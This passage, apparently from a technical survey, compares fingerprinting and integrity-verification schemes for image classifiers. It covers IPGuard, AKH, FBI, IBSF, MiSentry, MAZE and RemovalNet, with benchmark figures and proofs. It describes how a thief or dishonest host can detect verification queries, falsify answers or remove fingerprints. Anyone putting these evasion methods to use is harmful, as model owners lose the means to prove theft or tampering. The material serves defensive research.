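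SACBench is also easy because its derived and independent models are far apart on the quantity in Godinot and colleagues' bound. This quantity is how often the suspect's label differs from the protected model's on inputs the protected model gets wrong. Godinot and colleagues measured it for every pair of models in both collections, and in ModelReuse the two groups overlapped a lot. The pairs in SACBench also varied less, so its derived and independent models may be a narrow sample of those an owner would encounter.

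This favours AKH and SAC, because both rely on natural mistakes. Guan and colleagues designed SAC and also trained the models on which it does so well, and their procedure happened to produce models that such queries separate easily. The perfect score for adversarial extraction comes entirely from SACBench, because ModelReuse has no models extracted that way. AKH's results on ModelReuse are better evidence for it. It matched the best existing schemes there on dog breeds and beat them on flowers, although the two groups overlapped.

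For this comparison, Godinot and colleagues rebuilt IPGuard and ModelDiff, but not conferrable examples or universal perturbations, the two adversarial methods designed to detect extraction. IPGuard's 12% therefore shows that queries close to a single boundary are poor at detecting extraction, but not that all adversarial queries are. In a poster about the same work, Godinot, Tredan and colleagues (2025) call for harder benchmarks and point out that nobody has analysed the cases in which fingerprints fail.

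### Measuring shared mistakes with FBI

*FBI*, short for fingerprinting with benign inputs (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022), also uses unaltered photographs. It uses even less of each answer than AKH, considering only whether each model labels a photograph correctly. If the photographs have no labels, it treats the majority answer of several known models as correct.

For each query, let $p$ record whether the protected model is right and $s$ whether the suspect is. Let $q(s,p)$ be the share of queries with a given combination, and $q(s)$ and $q(p)$ the shares for each model alone. The mutual information

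$$I = \sum_{s,p} q(s,p)\,\log_2\frac{q(s,p)}{q(s)\,q(p)}$$

measures how much one model's record reveals about the other's. It is zero if the two records are unrelated. To turn it into a distance, FBI divides it by the smaller of the two entropies, $H_S$ and $H_P$, and subtracts the result from 1:

$$D = 1 - \frac{I}{\min(H_S, H_P)}$$

The entropy of a record is its uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for a model that is right on half the queries and 0 for one that is always right or always wrong. An exact copy has a distance of 0, and a model with an unrelated record has a distance of 1.

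Suppose the owner sends 100 photographs, of which the protected model gets half right:

| | Derived model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 40 |
| Only the protected model right | 5 | 10 |
| Only the suspect right | 5 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 20 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Distance | 0.47 | 0.96 |

The independent model is the more accurate of the two on these photographs, but its mistakes have little to do with the protected model's.

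FBI records whether each answer is right or wrong but ignores which wrong label a model gives, so it needs some photographs that the protected model gets right and some that it gets wrong. If the protected model gets every query wrong, its record is constant and reveals nothing about the suspect's. With 100 such queries, FBI detected 0.1% of the derived models. Replacing five of them with photographs that the protected model gets right raised this to 85%, and a mixture of 30 right and 70 wrong gave the best result, about 92%. AKH can use mistakes alone because it compares the labels.

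Maho and colleagues tested FBI on 35 published ImageNet classifiers and 1,046 modified versions of them. Six of the 35 share a basic design but come from different training runs, and the experiment treated them as unrelated. With the 30/70 mixture and a 5% false-alarm rate, FBI detected 55% of the derived models with 20 queries and 91% with 100, and it needed about 160 to detect 95%. Receiving the suspect model's top three or top five classes didn't help, because FBI then had more quantities to estimate from the same number of answers.

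The owner needs far fewer queries if they already have every model the suspect could be, including the modified versions. They can then choose each photograph based on the earlier answers, to rule out as many candidates as possible. The owner needed at most three queries to determine whether the suspect belonged to a given family. In practice, a thief can easily make a version the owner doesn't have, and the owner then needs the statistical test.

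### When the host changes the inputs

A host can disturb a fingerprint without modifying the stolen model's weights by processing every picture before classifying it, for example by compressing it or reducing the number of colours. Ordinary photographs usually keep their labels under such changes, while an adversarial query just past the decision boundary may return to its original class.

Maho and colleagues compared FBI with IPGuard under several of these changes. In the second version of FBI, the owner picks the photographs on which a collection of known models disagree most. The table shows detection rates with 100 queries and 5% false alarms:

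| Change | IPGuard | FBI, 30/70 mixture | FBI, disputed photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 100% | 95% | 99% |
| Evening out the contrast | 27% | 90% | 100% |
| Fewer colours | 9% | 95% | 99% |
| Adding random noise, majority vote over 100 noisy copies | 26% | 79% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 0.5% | 94% | 94% |
| Pruning weights in all layers | 73% | 90% | 94% |

IPGuard withstood compression but largely failed under three of the four changes to the input. Noise with a majority vote was also the hardest case for FBI.

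These numbers probably understate IPGuard's performance. Maho and colleagues built its queries with a fast attack designed to alter pictures as little as possible, which leaves them barely past the boundary. Cao and colleagues had already found that the distance from the boundary strongly affects the result. IPGuard detected every fine-tuned copy in the comparison by Godinot and colleagues, but only 0.5% in the test by Maho and colleagues.

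FBI has not been tested against extraction, the hardest kind of theft, either. Maho and colleagues assumed that the thief lacks the data or computing power to train a network, so none of the 1,046 modified versions were made that way.

### Later adversarial schemes against AKH

Two newer adversarial schemes, AnaFP and IrisFP, include AKH in their comparisons. Yang and colleagues tested AnaFP in four settings and Geng and colleagues tested IrisFP in eleven. The new scheme had a higher AUC than AKH in all fifteen. AKH in turn had a higher AUC than IPGuard in fourteen, the exception being handwritten digits in the AnaFP tests. The table gives six of the fifteen:

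| Protected model | IPGuard | AKH | New scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (Yang and colleagues) | 0.715 | 0.723 | AnaFP 0.957 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (Yang and colleagues) | 0.725 | 0.802 | AnaFP 0.893 |
| Protein classifier (Yang and colleagues) | 0.636 | 0.854 | AnaFP 0.926 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (Geng and colleagues) | 0.675 | 0.710 | IrisFP 0.893 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (Geng and colleagues) | 0.654 | 0.785 | IrisFP 0.916 |
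| Transformer, Tiny-ImageNet (Geng and colleagues) | 0.778 | 0.806 | IrisFP 0.887 |

AnaFP's advantage is largest for copies that a thief has trained further. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.979 for fine-tuned copies, compared with 0.848 for AKH, and 0.983 for adversarially trained copies, compared with 0.627. The advantage almost disappears for distilled models on CIFAR-100, where AnaFP's AUC was 0.596 and AKH's was 0.592, and AKH was slightly ahead when the thief had pruned the model before distilling it.

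AKH scored 0.627 for adversarial training, yet it detected 92% of the adversarially trained models in SACBench. The labels used in training may explain the difference. The models in SACBench learned from the protected model's answers, including its mistakes. A thief who has the weights can instead train the copy on correct labels, which corrects those mistakes. Yang and colleagues describe AKH's queries as training pictures that the protected model gets wrong, whereas Godinot and colleagues suggest the test set. If the thief fine-tunes on the same training pictures, the copy learns the right answers to the fingerprint queries themselves.

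Geng and colleagues give another description of AKH, as adversarial examples that start from inputs the model already misclassifies. That is closer to the improved version of IPGuard than to the plain baseline. But they report that AKH took 11 seconds to prepare, compared with 59 for IPGuard, which would fit the plain baseline better. Their figures for AKH may therefore not come from tests on unaltered photographs.

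### Where boundary queries still have an advantage

Part of the newer schemes' advantage comes from extra information. AnaFP and IrisFP prepare the fingerprint using local models, some derived from the protected model and others trained independently, while AKH uses only the protected model and a set of labelled pictures. In tests by Yang and colleagues, AKH took 20 seconds for a ResNet-18, compared with 33 minutes for AnaFP.

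On CIFAR-10, IrisFP's adversarial pictures alone had an AUC of 0.691, slightly below the 0.710 that AKH reached in the same experiment with natural mistakes, which are ordinary pictures the model misclassifies. IrisFP moved ahead once Geng and colleagues kept only the most distinctive pictures, and most of its final lead came from grouping them and setting individual thresholds. An owner could apply the same steps to natural mistakes, but neither team tested this. IrisFP's lead is therefore weak evidence that adversarial pictures make better queries. AnaFP's lead is stronger evidence because AnaFP mainly works by placing queries at the right distance from the boundary, although it also uses its local models to discard unsuitable pictures.

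Carefully placed boundary queries have the best results so far against a thief who takes the weights and trains the copy further. Against extraction, inputs that the model naturally misclassifies clearly beat IPGuard, but the results are closer when they are compared with adversarial methods designed for extraction. In distillation tests by Yang and colleagues, universal perturbations scored 0.679 on CIFAR-10, while AKH, which uses natural mistakes, scored 0.616. The two methods scored almost the same on CIFAR-100.

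An owner can also make as many boundary queries as needed, whereas the supply of ordinary pictures that a classifier gets wrong is limited. A classifier with 95% accuracy gets 500 out of 10,000 test pictures wrong, which is plenty for a fingerprint of 100 queries, but one with 99.9% accuracy gets only ten wrong. Maho and colleagues acknowledge that FBI can't handle almost perfect classifiers, though they expect the most valuable models to be for difficult tasks, where mistakes remain common.

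Some of the few remaining mistakes may also be labeling errors in the data. If someone has labeled a photograph of a dog "cat", a model that answers "dog" appears to be wrong, and every other good model will give the same answer. The owner has to remove such pictures from the fingerprint because an independent model would match on them.

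## Can the host of a model recognise verification queries?

A thief who recognises fingerprint queries can refuse them or return wrong labels, and a dishonest host can answer them from a clean copy of the owner's model. Both can defeat the test without changing the model's weights.

Researchers first demonstrated this kind of evasion on watermarks. In *Have You Stolen My Model?*, Hitaj and Mancini (2018) attacked a watermark made of abstract images with fixed labels. Their thief trains a small additional network to separate photographs from abstract or computer-generated images. This detector reuses the stolen model's layers to analyse each picture, so training it takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Detectors built on five well-known ImageNet networks were 93% to 96% accurate. Refusing to answer could arouse suspicion, so the thief returns a random class for each flagged picture. With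 a thousand classes, the owner has a one in a thousand chance of seeing the expected label.

Another attack works without recognising verification queries. The thief steals several models for the same task from different owners and returns the majority answer. Ordinary pictures still get the correct label because all the models are accurate. Only one model has learned the special label for a given abstract image in a watermark, so the others outvote it. With seven models that read handwritten digits, each owner could verify about a quarter of their watermark, and with three models about a third. The same attack should work against a fingerprint with good uniqueness, because the other models in the vote are independent of the protected one and rarely give the expected label.

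A host can easily spot abstract images among photographs, so *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You* (2019) proposed watermark inputs that resemble ordinary ones. Most fingerprint queries already resemble ordinary inputs because they are photographs with small alterations.

### What false alarms cost

Lukas and colleagues tested whether a thief could detect their conferrable queries. They trained a detector on ordinary images and on adversarial examples from three standard attacks, then tested it on the fingerprint queries. The detector's AUC was 0.67 when no pixel had changed by more than 0.025, and it rose with larger changes. They consider the detector too unreliable for a thief, because only a small fraction of the requests to a service would be fingerprint queries.

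Suppose a thief's service receives a million ordinary pictures and 100 fingerprint queries, and the thief screens them with a detector whose AUC is 0.67. That AUC allows many combinations of hits and false alarms. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width for both kinds of picture, catching 30% of the queries means also flagging about 12.6% of the ordinary pictures. The detector then flags 30 queries and 126,000 ordinary pictures, so only about one flagged picture in 4,200 is a fingerprint query.

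Catching 30% of the verification queries would be just enough for the thief to escape identification. Models retrained on the protected model's labels matched on 85% of the queries with the faintest alterations, and the threshold was 63%. If the thief gives random answers to 30 of the 100 queries, about three of them still match by chance, so the matching rate falls to 0.7 × 85 + 3 = 62.5%. But the customers who sent the 126,000 flagged pictures also get random answers, which lowers the service's accuracy from about 89% to 79%. Lukas and colleagues count a fingerprint as removed only if the stolen model stays at least 85.55% accurate, so this thief would fail by their standard.

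A better-prepared thief might succeed, because the detector in this test had never seen a conferrable query, and a thief with enough computing power could generate some from the stolen model. The thief could also count alarms per account instead of judging each picture separately. In the example, an ordinary customer who sends 100 pictures sets off about 13 alarms, give or take three, while an owner who sends the whole fingerprint from one account sets off about 30. To avoid detection, the owner would have to spread the queries over several accounts or mix them with ordinary pictures.

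Lukas and colleagues' formal definition of a non-evasive fingerprint is also weaker than their description of it. The definition requires that a detector can't tell fingerprint queries from other adversarial examples of the same size. A thief doesn't need to tell them apart, and can give false answers to every adversarial example because few paying customers send them.

False alarms do much less harm to a dishonest host. It uses the original model to answer flagged pictures, so a customer whose picture it flags by mistake still gets the service the owner intended. If the host has compressed the model to save money, a false-alarm rate of 12.6% costs it about an eighth of the savings, plus the cost of running the detector.

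A dishonest host has to catch more of the queries than a thief does. The thief in the example could safely miss 70 out of 100, whereas one changed label can be enough to expose a host in an integrity test. With an AUC of 0.67, catching even 90% of the queries would mean flagging about three quarters of the ordinary traffic, and there would be little point in altering the model. The host needs a much better detector, but integrity queries are much easier to detect than conferrable ones.

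### Five ways to make a sensitive query

Hoque and colleagues tested five schemes that search for the sensitive inputs an integrity test needs:

| Scheme | How it makes a query |
|---|---|
| SSF | Alters a photograph until the model's output reacts strongly to small changes in the weights |
| IBSF | Alters a photograph until several classes are nearly tied |
| SDBF | Also looks for a near-tie, but where the scores react steeply |
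| PublicCheck | Alters a compressed description of a photograph until the label changes |
| MiSentry | Alters a photograph until the original model disagrees with a collection of modified ones |

Sensitive-sample fingerprinting (SSF) is the method that He and colleagues first called VerIDeep. In the later version of their paper, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, they report that it needs up to a thousand times fewer queries than earlier approaches.

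IBSF, the method of *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, picks a group $S$ of $K$ classes and changes the pixels to maximise

$$-\sum_{i \in S} p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. When $K$ is at least 3, this pushes all the probabilities in the group towards $1/K$. A tie between many classes is more sensitive than a tie between two, because more classes can take the lead. If each tied class is equally likely to win after a modification, the label changes half the time with two classes and nine times out of ten with ten. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacker changed the model just enough to alter its answer on a chosen picture. A single query detected this 35.7% of the time with two classes and 65.2% with ten.

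*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with a search for steep parts of the decision boundary. It brings the highest logits close together while making them as large as possible. Large logits help because a given percentage change in the weights shifts a logit of 20 more than it shifts a logit of 2.

*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) makes its queries with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from it. Small changes to the code alter features such as texture or colour, so the result looks smoother than a picture with altered pixels. The method can find its queries using only the model's answers, and five queries were enough to detect every attacked or compressed model in the tests. A trusted third party gives each customer fresh, single-use queries, which keeps the host from preparing answers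 to old ones.

*Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces MiSentry. The method also limits the entropy of the model's answer, a measure of how evenly probability is spread across the possible outputs, to a range typical of ordinary inputs.

A host can examine how the model responds to a picture as well as how the picture looks. MiSentry's limit addresses something that the picture's appearance doesn't show. The SSF paper, by He and colleagues, argues that a host could not recognise SSF queries because they are so similar to common inputs. The IBSF paper describes its queries as almost indistinguishable from the photographs they came from, and criticises PublicCheck's for more visible flaws, such as a wolf's distorted eye.

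### Why sensitivity makes a query recognisable

Hoque and colleagues proved that queries which are more sensitive than ordinary inputs can never be perfectly hidden, whatever scheme produces them. Let $s_F$ be the average sensitivity of the fingerprint queries, or how often their labels change under a random modification from the range $T$, and $s_G$ that of ordinary inputs. The excess sensitivity is

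$$\Delta = s_F - s_G$$

A host can use this excess to detect fingerprint queries. It draws one modified model from $T$, runs each incoming picture through both this model and the original, and flags the picture if the two labels differ. By the definition of sensitivity, this rule flags a share $s_F$ of the fingerprint queries and a share $s_G$ of the ordinary inputs.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the fingerprint queries that a detector flags and the ordinary inputs that it lets through. Guessing gives 50%, however rare the fingerprint queries are. For this rule it is

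$$\frac{s_F + (1 - s_G)}{2} = \frac{1 + \Delta}{2}$$

The best possible detector must do at least as well, which proves the theorem for positive $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is negative, the host reverses the rule and flags pictures whose labels stay the same, so the general lower bound is $(1 + |\Delta|)/2$.

Hoque and colleagues reach the same result through the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. The best balanced accuracy for telling two distributions apart is $(1 + \text{TV})/2$, so the theorem also implies that the distance between verification queries and ordinary inputs is at least $|\Delta|$. Only queries with no excess sensitivity can have the same distribution as ordinary inputs.

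To measure the excess, they combined three network designs with three image collections and made 30 modified versions of each of the nine resulting models. The modifications were fine-tuning of the last layer, a change aimed at a single picture, a trojan, flipped bits in the stored weights, storing the weights with less precision, and pruning. Labels changed 49.4% of the time for SDBF's queries and 7.1% of the time for ordinary pictures. The excess is 0.423, so a detector with a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.423)/2, or 71%, must exist.

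The excess depends on which modifications the range $T$ contains. For SSF it was positive on average, but negative for four of the six kinds of modification. Under reduced precision, for example, the labels of SSF's queries changed 18.8% of the time and those of ordinary pictures 21.1%.

### Trained detectors

A host whose detector had a balanced accuracy of 71% would not be able to hide tampering for long. The rule in the proof catches only about half of SDBF's queries, and better versions of it would have to run every picture through several modified models. Hoque and colleagues therefore trained detectors that need to run only one model, once per picture. These detectors examine how close the highest probabilities are to one another, how large the logits are, and how far the model's internal representation of the picture is from those of ordinary pictures. For PublicCheck, they also look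 for traces of the autoencoder in the image.

To train such a detector, the host generates its own queries with the owner's scheme. It needs to know the method but not the secret queries. The table compares the balanced accuracy that the theorem guarantees with the results of these detectors, averaged over the nine models:

| Scheme | Excess sensitivity | Guaranteed balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy reached | AUC |
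|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSF | 0.059 | 52.9% | 99.8% | 1.000 |
| MiSentry | 0.137 | 56.9% | 95.6% | 0.989 |
| PublicCheck | 0.223 | 61.1% | 98.6% | 0.999 |
| IBSF | 0.387 | 69.3% | 99.9% | 1.000 |
| SDBF | 0.423 | 71.1% | 100.0% | 1.000 |

The detectors did far better than the theorem guarantees, and sensitivity is not the main reason. SSF's queries have hardly any excess sensitivity, yet the detector found almost all of them. Hoque and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from artefacts of the search, which leaves unusual patterns in the model's outputs and internal values. A better search might avoid these artefacts, but it could not reduce detection below the level the theorem guarantees without making the queries less sensitive.

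A host may not know which scheme the owner uses. Hoque and colleagues tested two such cases, one in which the host trains on all five schemes and one in which the owner's scheme is missing from the training data. The table shows the share of queries that the host caught:

| Scheme | Host knows the scheme | Host trains on all five | Host trains on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBSF | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
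| SDBF | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SSF | 99.8% | 100% | 98.0% |
| PublicCheck | 98.1% | 98.7% | 54.4% |
| MiSentry | 96.1% | 90.8% | 65.7% |

False alarms stayed below 5% on average in every case. Keeping the choice of scheme secret therefore helps very little if the host trains a detector on all the published schemes. A new scheme might escape detection for a while, but only if it differs enough from the older ones. IBSF, SDBF and SSF, for example, all adjust pixels by following the model's gradients, and a detector trained on one of them caught at least 95% of the queries from the other two.

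The averages in the last column combine very different results. When the host had no MiSentry queries to train on, it caught all of them on one model and only 1.8% on another. An owner can't count on the host missing most queries, because the result depends on the protected model as well as the scheme.

The host's motive also affects whether detection is practical. A host that compresses the model to save computing power would lose those savings if its detector needed the original model's outputs for every picture. A host that has planted a trojan would not have this problem, because its aim is not to save computing power.

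### How many queries the owner needs after filtering

Suppose the host answers every flagged query from the original model. A query then exposes the tampering only if it gets past the detector and its label changes. If these two events were independent, the probability would be $(1 - d)\,s_F$, where $d$ is the share of queries that the detector catches and $s_F$ is the share whose label changes. For MiSentry this gives (1 − 0.9607) × 20.8%, or about 0.82%. The measured value was lower, 0.61%, because the detector tends to catch the most sensitive queries.

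Hoque and colleagues calculated how many queries an owner must send to see at least ten changed labels with a probability of 95%:

| Queries | Label changes before filtering | Label changes after filtering | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBF | 49.4% | at most 0.002% | at least 708,000 |
| SSF | 13.0% | 0.010% | 151,400 |
| IBSF | 45.8% | 0.016% | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4% | 0.38% | 4,082 |
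| MiSentry | 20.8% | 0.61% | 2,589 |
| Ordinary pictures | 7.1% | 7.0% | 221 |
| PublicCheck, detector trained on MiSentry | 29.4% | 22.8% | 66 |

SDBF would need fewer than 30 queries without filtering. With filtering, none of its changed labels got past the detector in 135,000 trials, so the figure of 708,000 is only a lower limit. All five schemes did worse than ordinary pictures, although they were designed to do better.

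The comparison changes little if the owner requires one changed label instead of ten. The owner would then need about 42 ordinary pictures or 493 MiSentry queries.

Even the highest number of queries would cost only about 71 dollars at Amazon's 2018 price, but generating them would be slow. In the IBSF paper's measurements, SSF took 141 seconds per query for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At that speed, a single graphics card would need about eight months to generate 151,400 queries.

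The last row of the table is the host's worst result among all the combinations that Hoque and colleagues tried. A detector trained only on MiSentry caught 25% of PublicCheck's queries, and the owner needed 66 queries, less than a third of the number of ordinary pictures.

Ordinary pictures are not always a good substitute, however. The figure of 221 is based on an average over all six kinds of modification, some of them severe. Fine-tuning the last layer changed the labels of only 0.24% of ordinary pictures. At that rate, an owner would need about 6,500 of them to see ten changes. Sensitive queries would be most useful against such subtle tampering, but a host with a good detector filters them out.

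### Trying to hide the queries

Hoque and colleagues next tried to make sensitive queries harder to recognise. They first tightened MiSentry's limit on entropy step by step for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Between the loosest and the tightest setting, the share of queries the host caught fell from 95.0% to 72.4%, but the share that changed labels also fell, from 26.8% to 17.6%.

The owner still gains from the tighter limit. If detection and label changes were independent, the share of queries that expose the tampering would rise from 0.05 × 26.8%, or 1.3%, to 0.276 × 17.6%, or 4.9%. That remains below the 7% average for ordinary pictures across the nine models, and the true figure is probably lower than 4.9% because detectors tend to catch the most sensitive queries.

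A detector that used only the model's internal values still caught 46.7% of the queries at the tightest setting, compared with 36.2% for one that used only its outputs. Hoque and colleagues therefore designed a new scheme, MAZE, that restricts both the internal values and the outputs. Like MiSentry, MAZE starts from ordinary pictures and searches for changes that make the original model disagree with a collection of modified models. It also keeps the original model's internal values for each changed picture close to those for ordinary pictures, and requires the top class to lead the second by more than it does in the 10% of ordinary pictures with the smallest leads.

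A host that knew the scheme recognised 60.5% of MAZE's queries, a far smaller share than for the other schemes. The share fell to 46.5% when the host trained on all six schemes without knowing which one the owner used, and to 25.2% when it had no MAZE queries to train on.

These results make MAZE's queries look harder to detect than they are. For 26.2% of the queries, the search found no acceptable change and returned the original picture, which no detector could recognise as altered. A host that knew the scheme caught 76.4% of the remaining queries.

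MAZE's queries also lost almost all their sensitivity. The queries it managed to alter changed labels 7.19% of the time, compared with 7.095% for ordinary pictures, so the owner would need 216 of them instead of 221. The required lead over the runner-up explains much of this loss, since it excludes pictures close to the decision boundary, whose labels change most easily.

The figure of 216 assumes that the host filters out no queries. If the host catches 76.4% of the altered queries, and its chance of catching one doesn't depend on whether the label changes, only about 1.7% of the altered queries expose the tampering. The owner would then need more than 900 altered queries, about four times the number needed with unaltered photographs. If the host knows the scheme, the owner is better off sending unaltered photographs.

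The theorem applies to any set of inputs, however carefully the owner chooses those photographs. The host could recognise even ordinary photographs that happen to lie near the decision boundary, which have no artefacts to detect, if their labels change more often than those of other photographs.

### Does the theorem apply to ownership fingerprints?

Hoque and colleagues apply the theorem to integrity tests. Ownership queries do not need excess sensitivity, but independent models should label them differently from the original, which can reveal the queries in much the same way. The proof works for any collection of models that the host can compare with the original, so $T$ can also stand for a range of independent models. The calculation below is an inference from the theorem and published matching rates, not a result from the papers.

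Suppose a thief has an exact copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier that Cao and colleagues protected with IPGuard, along with an independent model. The thief flags every picture that the two models label differently. No independent model agreed with the protected classifier on more than 9% of IPGuard's queries, so this rule flags at least 91% of them.

The protected classifier was about 91% accurate on test pictures. If the independent model is equally accurate, the two disagree on at most 9% + 9% = 18% of those pictures, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. The difference is at least 0.91 − 0.18 = 0.73, and the balanced accuracy is at least

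$$\frac{1 + 0.73}{2} = 0.865$$

or just over 86%. IPGuard's high uniqueness is what makes its queries so easy to recognise in this way.

Conferrable queries are harder for a host to recognise. With the smallest alterations, independent models matched on 42% of them and disagreed on the other 58%, whereas two CIFAR-10 models with an accuracy of about 89% disagree on at most 22% of ordinary images. That gap of at least 36 percentage points guarantees a balanced accuracy of only 68% for a host that flags queries on which the models disagree. The drawback for the owner is a less unique fingerprint, because independent models match on these queries more often.

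Watermarks involve a similar trade-off between robustness and concealment. *Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024) finds that robust watermarks resist removal by changing the model's answers to many inputs around the watermark, which makes them easier to evade. The paper proposes a method that it reports is robust without being easier to evade.

A thief would gain little from applying the rule for IPGuard directly, because it requires an independent model, and a thief who already has one of equal quality has no reason to steal another. Answering the flagged pictures with the independent model's labels would be the same as serving that model, since the two models agree on all the other pictures. Answering them at random could lower the accuracy from 91% to as low as about 84%.

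But the thief can also train a detector in advance, as the dishonest host does. With a copy of the protected model, the thief can generate queries using any published ownership scheme and train the detector to recognise them. Hoque and colleagues did not test ownership schemes, but some of these queries resemble the ones their detectors caught. For example, IrisFP, by Geng and colleagues, aims for queries to which the model assigns nearly equal probabilities across all classes, much as IBSF does. An accurate classifier seldom does this for an ordinary photograph, so a thief who checks the probabilities would probably notice the queries.

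Photographs that the protected model naturally gets wrong have no such artefacts, although a thief with an independent model could still flag many of them. A thief who notices a test can falsify the answers, and Sano and colleagues point out that the thief may also fine-tune or retrain the model so that later tests fail.

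## Can fine-tuning or retraining remove a fingerprint?

Ordinary fine-tuning and pruning seldom remove a good fingerprint, but adversarial training or an attack designed to remove it can. The result depends on how far the change moves the decision boundary near the owner's queries. A query still matches as long as its original top class still scores highest after the thief's changes.

### How far each change moves the boundary

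Fine-tuning often changes a stolen model little because the model is already accurate. With cross-entropy loss, each training image pushes up the logit of its correct class in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for that class. This factor is about 0.9 for an untrained network with ten classes, where $p$ is about 0.1, but it may be only 0.01 for a stolen classifier, where $p$ may be 0.99.

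If the thief fine-tunes only the last layer, the earlier layers still compute the same features for every query, and only the mapping from features to logits can change. Fine-tuning all layers changes the features too. The thief's images don't contain the owner's alterations, so training doesn't keep the boundary fixed near the queries, and the boundary can move there without reducing accuracy. Resetting the last layer before training moves the boundary further, because that layer has to learn to separate the classes again.

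Pruning disturbs all the logits. Retraining afterwards restores the model's answers to ordinary images, but it doesn't target the answers to the fingerprint queries.

Distillation changes the model more because it starts from a new network. Adversarial training, unlike these methods, moves the decision boundary on purpose. If the owner's fingerprint is a cat image with an alteration of size 0.3, and the copy has been trained to ignore alterations up to 0.5, the copy will label the image as a cat and the fingerprint won't match.

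A network trained from scratch on correct labels is an independent model. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues measured mutation rates of 6% for a fine-tuned copy, 39% for an adversarially trained one and 71% for an independent model of the same design. However, the types of modification do not always rank in the same order by how much they damage a fingerprint. Long fine-tuning can do more damage than light pruning, and for AnaFP, Yang and colleagues found distilled copies much harder to recognise than adversarially trained ones.

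### Removal tests on conferrable examples

Lukas and colleagues ran the broadest set of removal tests on a single fingerprint. On CIFAR-10, the protected model's accuracy was 89.3%, and they counted an attack as failed if it lowered the copy's accuracy below 85.55%.

| What the thief does | Accuracy | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the last layer | 89.6% | Survives |
| Fine-tunes all layers | 89.6% | Survives |
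| Resets the last layer, then retrains all layers | 87.3% | Survives |
| Prunes 80% of the weights | 87.0% | Survives |
| Prunes 90% of the weights | 83.4% | Attack fails because accuracy is too low |
| Trains a new network on the protected model's labels | 89.2% | Survives |
| Does the same with half of the labels corrected | 89.5% | Survives |
| Trains a new network on those labels adversarially | 89.8% | Removed |
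| Adapts a network trained on other pictures, using the owner's data | 89.6% | Removed |
| Adapts the same network, using similar data | 88.2% | Survives |

The results for fine-tuning were even clearer on the hundred ImageNet classes. Three kinds of fine-tuning left the matching rate at 100%. Resetting the last layer and retraining the whole network lowered the rate to 82%, but the highest rate for an independent model was 61%, so the stolen model would still have been identified. This retraining also reduced the model's accuracy from 55.7% to 45.0%.

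Adversarial training cut the matching rate on CIFAR-10 to 15%, which is below both the 75% threshold and the rate of more than 50% for independent models. The owner can't treat such a low rate as a sign of theft, because an honest company may also train its model adversarially to make it harder to fool.

An owner who uses adversarial training to make a model robust for its users also weakens any fingerprint made from adversarial examples. *SoK* (2023), a survey of how machine learning defences interfere with one another, notes that such fingerprints depend on the protected model being easy to fool.

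In the other successful attack, the thief started with a network already trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-10 using the protected model's labels. This network exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass through the owner's training images. Lukas and colleagues suspect that this was too little training to pass on the protected model's weaknesses. The fingerprint survived when the thief had only CINIC images.

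The more of the pictures a thief can label correctly, the fewer of the protected model's mistakes the new network learns. Suppose the protected model mislabels 1,000 of the thief's 10,000 pictures. A thief who knows the correct labels for a random half can fix about 500 of these mistakes, and the new network learns the rest. Lukas and colleagues tested correct-label shares of up to 80% and found that the matching rate fell as the share rose. The fingerprint still worked at shares of up to 50%. The extra labels helped hide the theft but did not make the stolen model more accurate, as its accuracy stayed between 89.1% and 89.5%.

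Another attempt used differentially private training, which limits how much a network can learn from any single example and so might have kept the protected model's peculiarities out of the copy. It failed solely because the resulting models were only about 76% accurate.

### Queries chosen to survive adversarial training

Lukas and colleagues suggest that an owner could include adversarially trained models among the local models used to search for queries. IrisFP already uses such models to select its fingerprints, and this worked well on CIFAR-10 but hardly at all on Tiny-ImageNet. Geng and colleagues used nine local derived models, of which three were fine-tuned, three distilled and three adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10, IrisFP also did well against changes that had not been made to any of these nine, such as pruning, so an owner may not need a local example of every modification.

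These experiments do not cover the attack that defeated conferrable examples. The adversarially trained copies in the IrisFP tests started from the protected model's weights. In the tests by Lukas and colleagues, the thief trained a new network, which keeps much less of the original boundary.

### RemovalNet

In *REMOVALNET*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) designed an attack to remove fingerprints. The thief has the protected model's weights but doesn't know the fingerprinting scheme or its queries. The attack is meant to preserve the model's answers to ordinary pictures while changing everything else a verifier might compare.

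The attack changes the copy's internal description of each picture and its output scores. It searches for a description that differs as much as possible from the original but that the later layers still assign to the same class, then trains the copy to produce it. It also blends each picture's scores with those of a very different picture. Suppose the stolen model scores a photograph of a cat 0.90 for cat, 0.06 for dog and 0.04 for frog, and a photograph of a frog 0.02, 0.08 and 0.90. A blend of 60% of the first and 40% of the second gives 0.55, 0.07 and 0.38. The answer is still cat, but the boundary with frog has moved much closer to the picture.

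For this, the thief needs pictures, which can be a small part of the owner's training data or similar public ones, and uses the stolen model to label them. In the smallest tests, 750 pictures of skin lesions or 400 of faces were enough.

Accuracy fell sharply at the start of the attack and then mostly recovered. The table compares the finished copies with the stolen model and with independent models that had the same design:

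| Task | Stolen model | After removal, owner's data | After removal, similar data | Independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 86.7% |
| Traffic signs | 92.3% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
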